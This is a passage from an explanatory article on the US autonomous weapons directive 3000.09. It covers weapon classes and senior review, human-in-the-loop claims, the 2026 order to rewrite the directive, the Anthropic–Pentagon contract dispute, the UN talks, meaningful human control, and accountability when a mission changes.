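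- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The table applies these rules to seven examples. The answers follow from the directive's definitions and are not official rulings.

| Weapon | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically while an operator watches | Operator-supervised | No |
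| Sentry gun that shoots people automatically while an operator watches | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Loitering weapon that searches for any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Armed drone that normally waits for an order to fire but also has an automatic mode | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive | No |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

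The ship's gun and the sentry gun both have a human on the loop, but only the sentry gun needs review, because it selects people as targets. The exempt weapons can still kill people. A crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment, so a defensive weapon that mistakes one for a missile could still be exempt.

The directive also defines how specific a target an operator has to select for a weapon to be semi-autonomous. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot finds a particular column of tanks and fires the missile at it. The same missile is working as an autonomous weapon if the pilot sends it to look for any tank of a particular model.

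Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that would require review unless they get approval first. This rule works only if they recognise when a use would require review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating, and that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

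The previous version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that the weapons would not choose new targets by themselves after losing contact. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical effect may be small, because a drone designed to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs review anyway. But the new exemption depends on whether designers intended this behaviour, whereas the old rule required them to prevent it.

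### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, does not require a human in the loop, although people often claim that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 text, points out that the directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop." The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase either.

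The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can vary from weapon to weapon. A person might choose the building a guided bomb will hit, while a ship's captain might decide only when to switch a gun to automatic mode, before any missile has appeared.

Other requirements make the phrase more concrete. Operators need training, a display that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and a clear way to switch functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. For example, a weapon sent to search one valley for 30 minutes must not continue into the next valley or search for longer, but nobody has to approve each attack inside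 those limits. The 2012 text mentioned only time, and adding area was useful because some weapons can fly a long way while they search.

Official statements can make the policy sound stricter than it is. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement may be accurate if automatic guns such as Phalanx don't count as AI. But it describes current practice, which the department can change without breaking the directive.

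Its planners are already considering such a change. According to the same report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The new text says a human in the loop initiates actions in current systems, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

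### How much the review restrains

There is little public evidence that the senior review has stopped or changed any weapon. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was still unclear whether any had. Strict criteria may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered nearly everything they wanted to build, but the record doesn't show which.

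Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Unlike the 2012 waiver, the 2023 waiver makes no exception for the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers examine the weapons they acquire.

Developers may also neglect guidance that nobody enforces. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, monitoring that the directive requires for any weapon that goes through senior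 review. The 10 projects are a small sample of more than 300, and they include early-stage work and tools that aren't weapons. More worryingly, the office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but does not specify how much human judgement an attack needs.

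No official announcement or public copy of a new directive appears to exist as of December 2026. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, but it may no longer be in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned the timetable in a letter and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that accidents could lead other countries to withdraw access to their bases and airspace. That would give an adversary a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an accident. The Pentagon has been expanding its work on these weapons. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the new command is meant to speed up a purchasing system that lags behind the technology.

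### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their products, at least if the armed forces agree. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

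The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A US appeals court upheld the designation, according to a C4ISRNET headline. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026).

The dispute is partly about who should set the limits. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The practical argument for this is that a commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no treaty specifically bans them and the directive allows them after review. A supplier's contract can set stricter limits than treaty law or the directive, but they apply only to that supplier's products, and the Pentagon can look for another company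 that will do the work without them.

### What the UN talks decided

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no protocol covers them specifically. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

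Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion in the talks as ones that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. This is close to the US definition of an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether it covers weapons with a human on the loop. If an operator watches a gun fire without using the override switch, lawyers could argue either that no human intervened or that the supervision was itself intervention, which would exclude the gun from the description.

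Before the review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. According to the conference chair's comments in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the talks are heading towards two categories of autonomous weapons, those banned under the laws of war and those allowed under regulation. States have yet to settle which weapons belong in each.

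The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, after a night of negotiation, with a two-year extension. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may now develop an "instrument", a general word for a formal international text, and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said one was still possible.

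Reported support for a treaty ranges from about 100 states to 163, probably because the reports count different things. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. About 100 wanted binding rules soon. A government could support the resolution and still prefer a text that creates no legal duties.

Supporters could also leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. A separate treaty would not need everyone's consent, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, which could include the main producers of these weapons.

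### Where governments and organisations differ

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's procedural objections also caused several formal meetings to be cancelled.

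The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the United States might develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This argument about competition is stronger against a treaty that rivals refuse to sign or secretly break than against one that they join and inspectors can check. Checking would be difficult, though, because a software update could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

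The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets might still allow most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones, because a pilot marks the target first.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has a similar list, but it includes weapons that people can't meaningfully control instead of those with unpredictable effects.

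The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2012 depends instead on how much control a person has. That ban would cover the radar-hunting Harpy. The Red Cross proposal might only restrict it, because Harpy doesn't aim at people, unless its long search makes the effects too unpredictable.

The Red Cross called the Geneva result a missed opportunity, and critics including Human Rights Watch described it as "pushing the can down the road".

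Even a total ban would restrict governments little if it used a definition as narrow as China's, so the definition in the final text matters as much as the ban itself.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that a person must have a real influence on what a weapon attacks. The term has no agreed legal definition. At a minimum, the person would need to know how the weapon behaves, what it is likely to find and what harm it could do, and have enough time and authority to refuse or stop the attack. An operator who approves every target after a two-second glance is in the loop but has very little of this control.

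The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser in one respect, because a person can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and then have no control over it. A commander who sends a missile against a bunker after a week of study has exercised considerable judgement, even if nobody can call the missile back.

Lawyers who want limits on time, area and type of target usually begin with an attacker's legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties require judgements about particular circumstances, which may change while the weapon is searching. Whether the human was in, on or out of the loop doesn't show how much those circumstances could have changed.

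Consider two weapons that attack any truck matching a stored description, with no person able to intervene. The first searches 1 square kilometre for 2 minutes. The second searches 400 square kilometres for 6 hours. Suppose that a civilian truck matching the description turns up once for every 1,000 square kilometres searched for an hour. The expected number of such trucks is the area multiplied by the time, divided by 1,000:

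- First weapon: 1 × (2 ÷ 60) ÷ 1,000, or about one in 30,000 searches
- Second weapon: 400 × 6 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 in every search

Both weapons have the human out of the loop, but the second is expected to meet 72,000 times as many civilian trucks. A commander could reasonably judge the first attack in advance, but would need far better information about the traffic to judge the second.

Limiting what a system can target also reduces the danger, as with guns that can fire only at incoming rockets. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people is one such limit, and would apply however closely an operator is watching.

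These tests have weaknesses too. A treaty would have to set numerical limits, and 30 minutes may be safe over an empty sea but far too long over a city. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm limits that are software settings. The US directive refers to the commander's intentions instead of numbers, but a careless commander can intend a system to operate over a very large area.

### Should a person have to approve every attack?

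A fixed rule that a human must be in the loop would be simpler. After an attack, an investigator could ask who approved it, and an attack with no record of approval would have broken the rule. The rule would also slow the spread of errors. If 500 drones had the same software fault and mistook buses for army trucks, they could attack hundreds of buses within minutes if they needed no approval. If ten operators each took a minute over every request, the drones could make at most ten attacks per minute, and somebody might recognise a bus after the first few.

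The first objection to requiring human approval is that some defences have no time for it, so governments that rely on automatic guns would be unlikely to sign such a rule. A jammed drone would also have to give up its attack unless approval given before launch counted, but counting it would make the rule much weaker.

The rule also sets no standard for how carefully the person decides, so the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would have complied with it.

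Lack of time is a problem mainly in the last seconds of a missile attack. A fixed requirement for human approval therefore makes most sense for attacks on people, and for attacks on objects when there is time to check them, with an exception for defence against incoming munitions. This exception would be narrower than the American one, which also allows operator-supervised weapons to attack other equipment. The requirement would still need rules on what operators must see and how many requests they may handle, because approval does not protect people if operators lack the information to judge an attack.

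### Who is responsible when the mission changes?

Suppose a commander orders an attack on an ammunition depot with a weapon that will take 40 minutes to arrive. After 20 minutes, the commander learns that families have taken shelter inside and wants to cancel the attack. If the weapon hits the depot anyway, who is responsible depends partly on the class of the system.

A scripted missile can't receive messages after launch, so nobody can carry out a new decision by the commander, and nobody is responsible for failing to send it. An investigator would therefore concentrate on the launch. The commander may have acted properly if there was no reason to expect civilians, but should have considered whether a weapon that nobody could recall was suitable for such a long flight. A planner who entered the wrong coordinates would be responsible for that mistake, and the manufacturer might be responsible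 for a faulty guidance system.

With a supervised aircraft, responsibility also depends on what people did after launch. If the commander waited until the 39th minute to pass on the news, the commander is responsible for the delay. If the operator overlooked a cancellation that arrived with ten minutes to spare, the operator made the mistake, but perhaps because a superior had assigned them too many aircraft. If the screen showed "attack cancelled" when the aircraft had rejected the order, the designer is more likely to be responsible. Time-stamped records of messages and screens can distinguish these cases, which is a strong reason to require them.

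An intelligent system could make its own changes during an attack. Suppose smoke hides the depot and the software selects a second building from its list of permitted targets. The commander is responsible for putting that building on the list and for the limits on the attack. The operator may not have known about the switch. The designers and testers are responsible if they should have expected the software to select targets badly, and so are the officials who approved the weapon if they ignored poor test results.

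Such a weapon could also do something harmful that each of these people reasonably expected it not to do. A court may then find no individual whose intention or carelessness caused the deaths, though the state still has obligations for what its forces did. The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November conference. The accountability gap is smaller for the supervised aircraft because a person made or missed a decision during the flight, although investigators may be tempted to blame that operator for a bad design.

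Armed forces can narrow the accountability gap by recording who approved the targets, area and duration, and who accepted the software's known faults. The US directive on autonomous weapons assigns duties to the people who authorise, direct and operate a weapon, whatever its class. It also requires a new senior review if a modified algorithm falls substantially outside what the reviewers approved. For example, approval of software that attacks only a specified depot does not cover a later version that can select the building next door.
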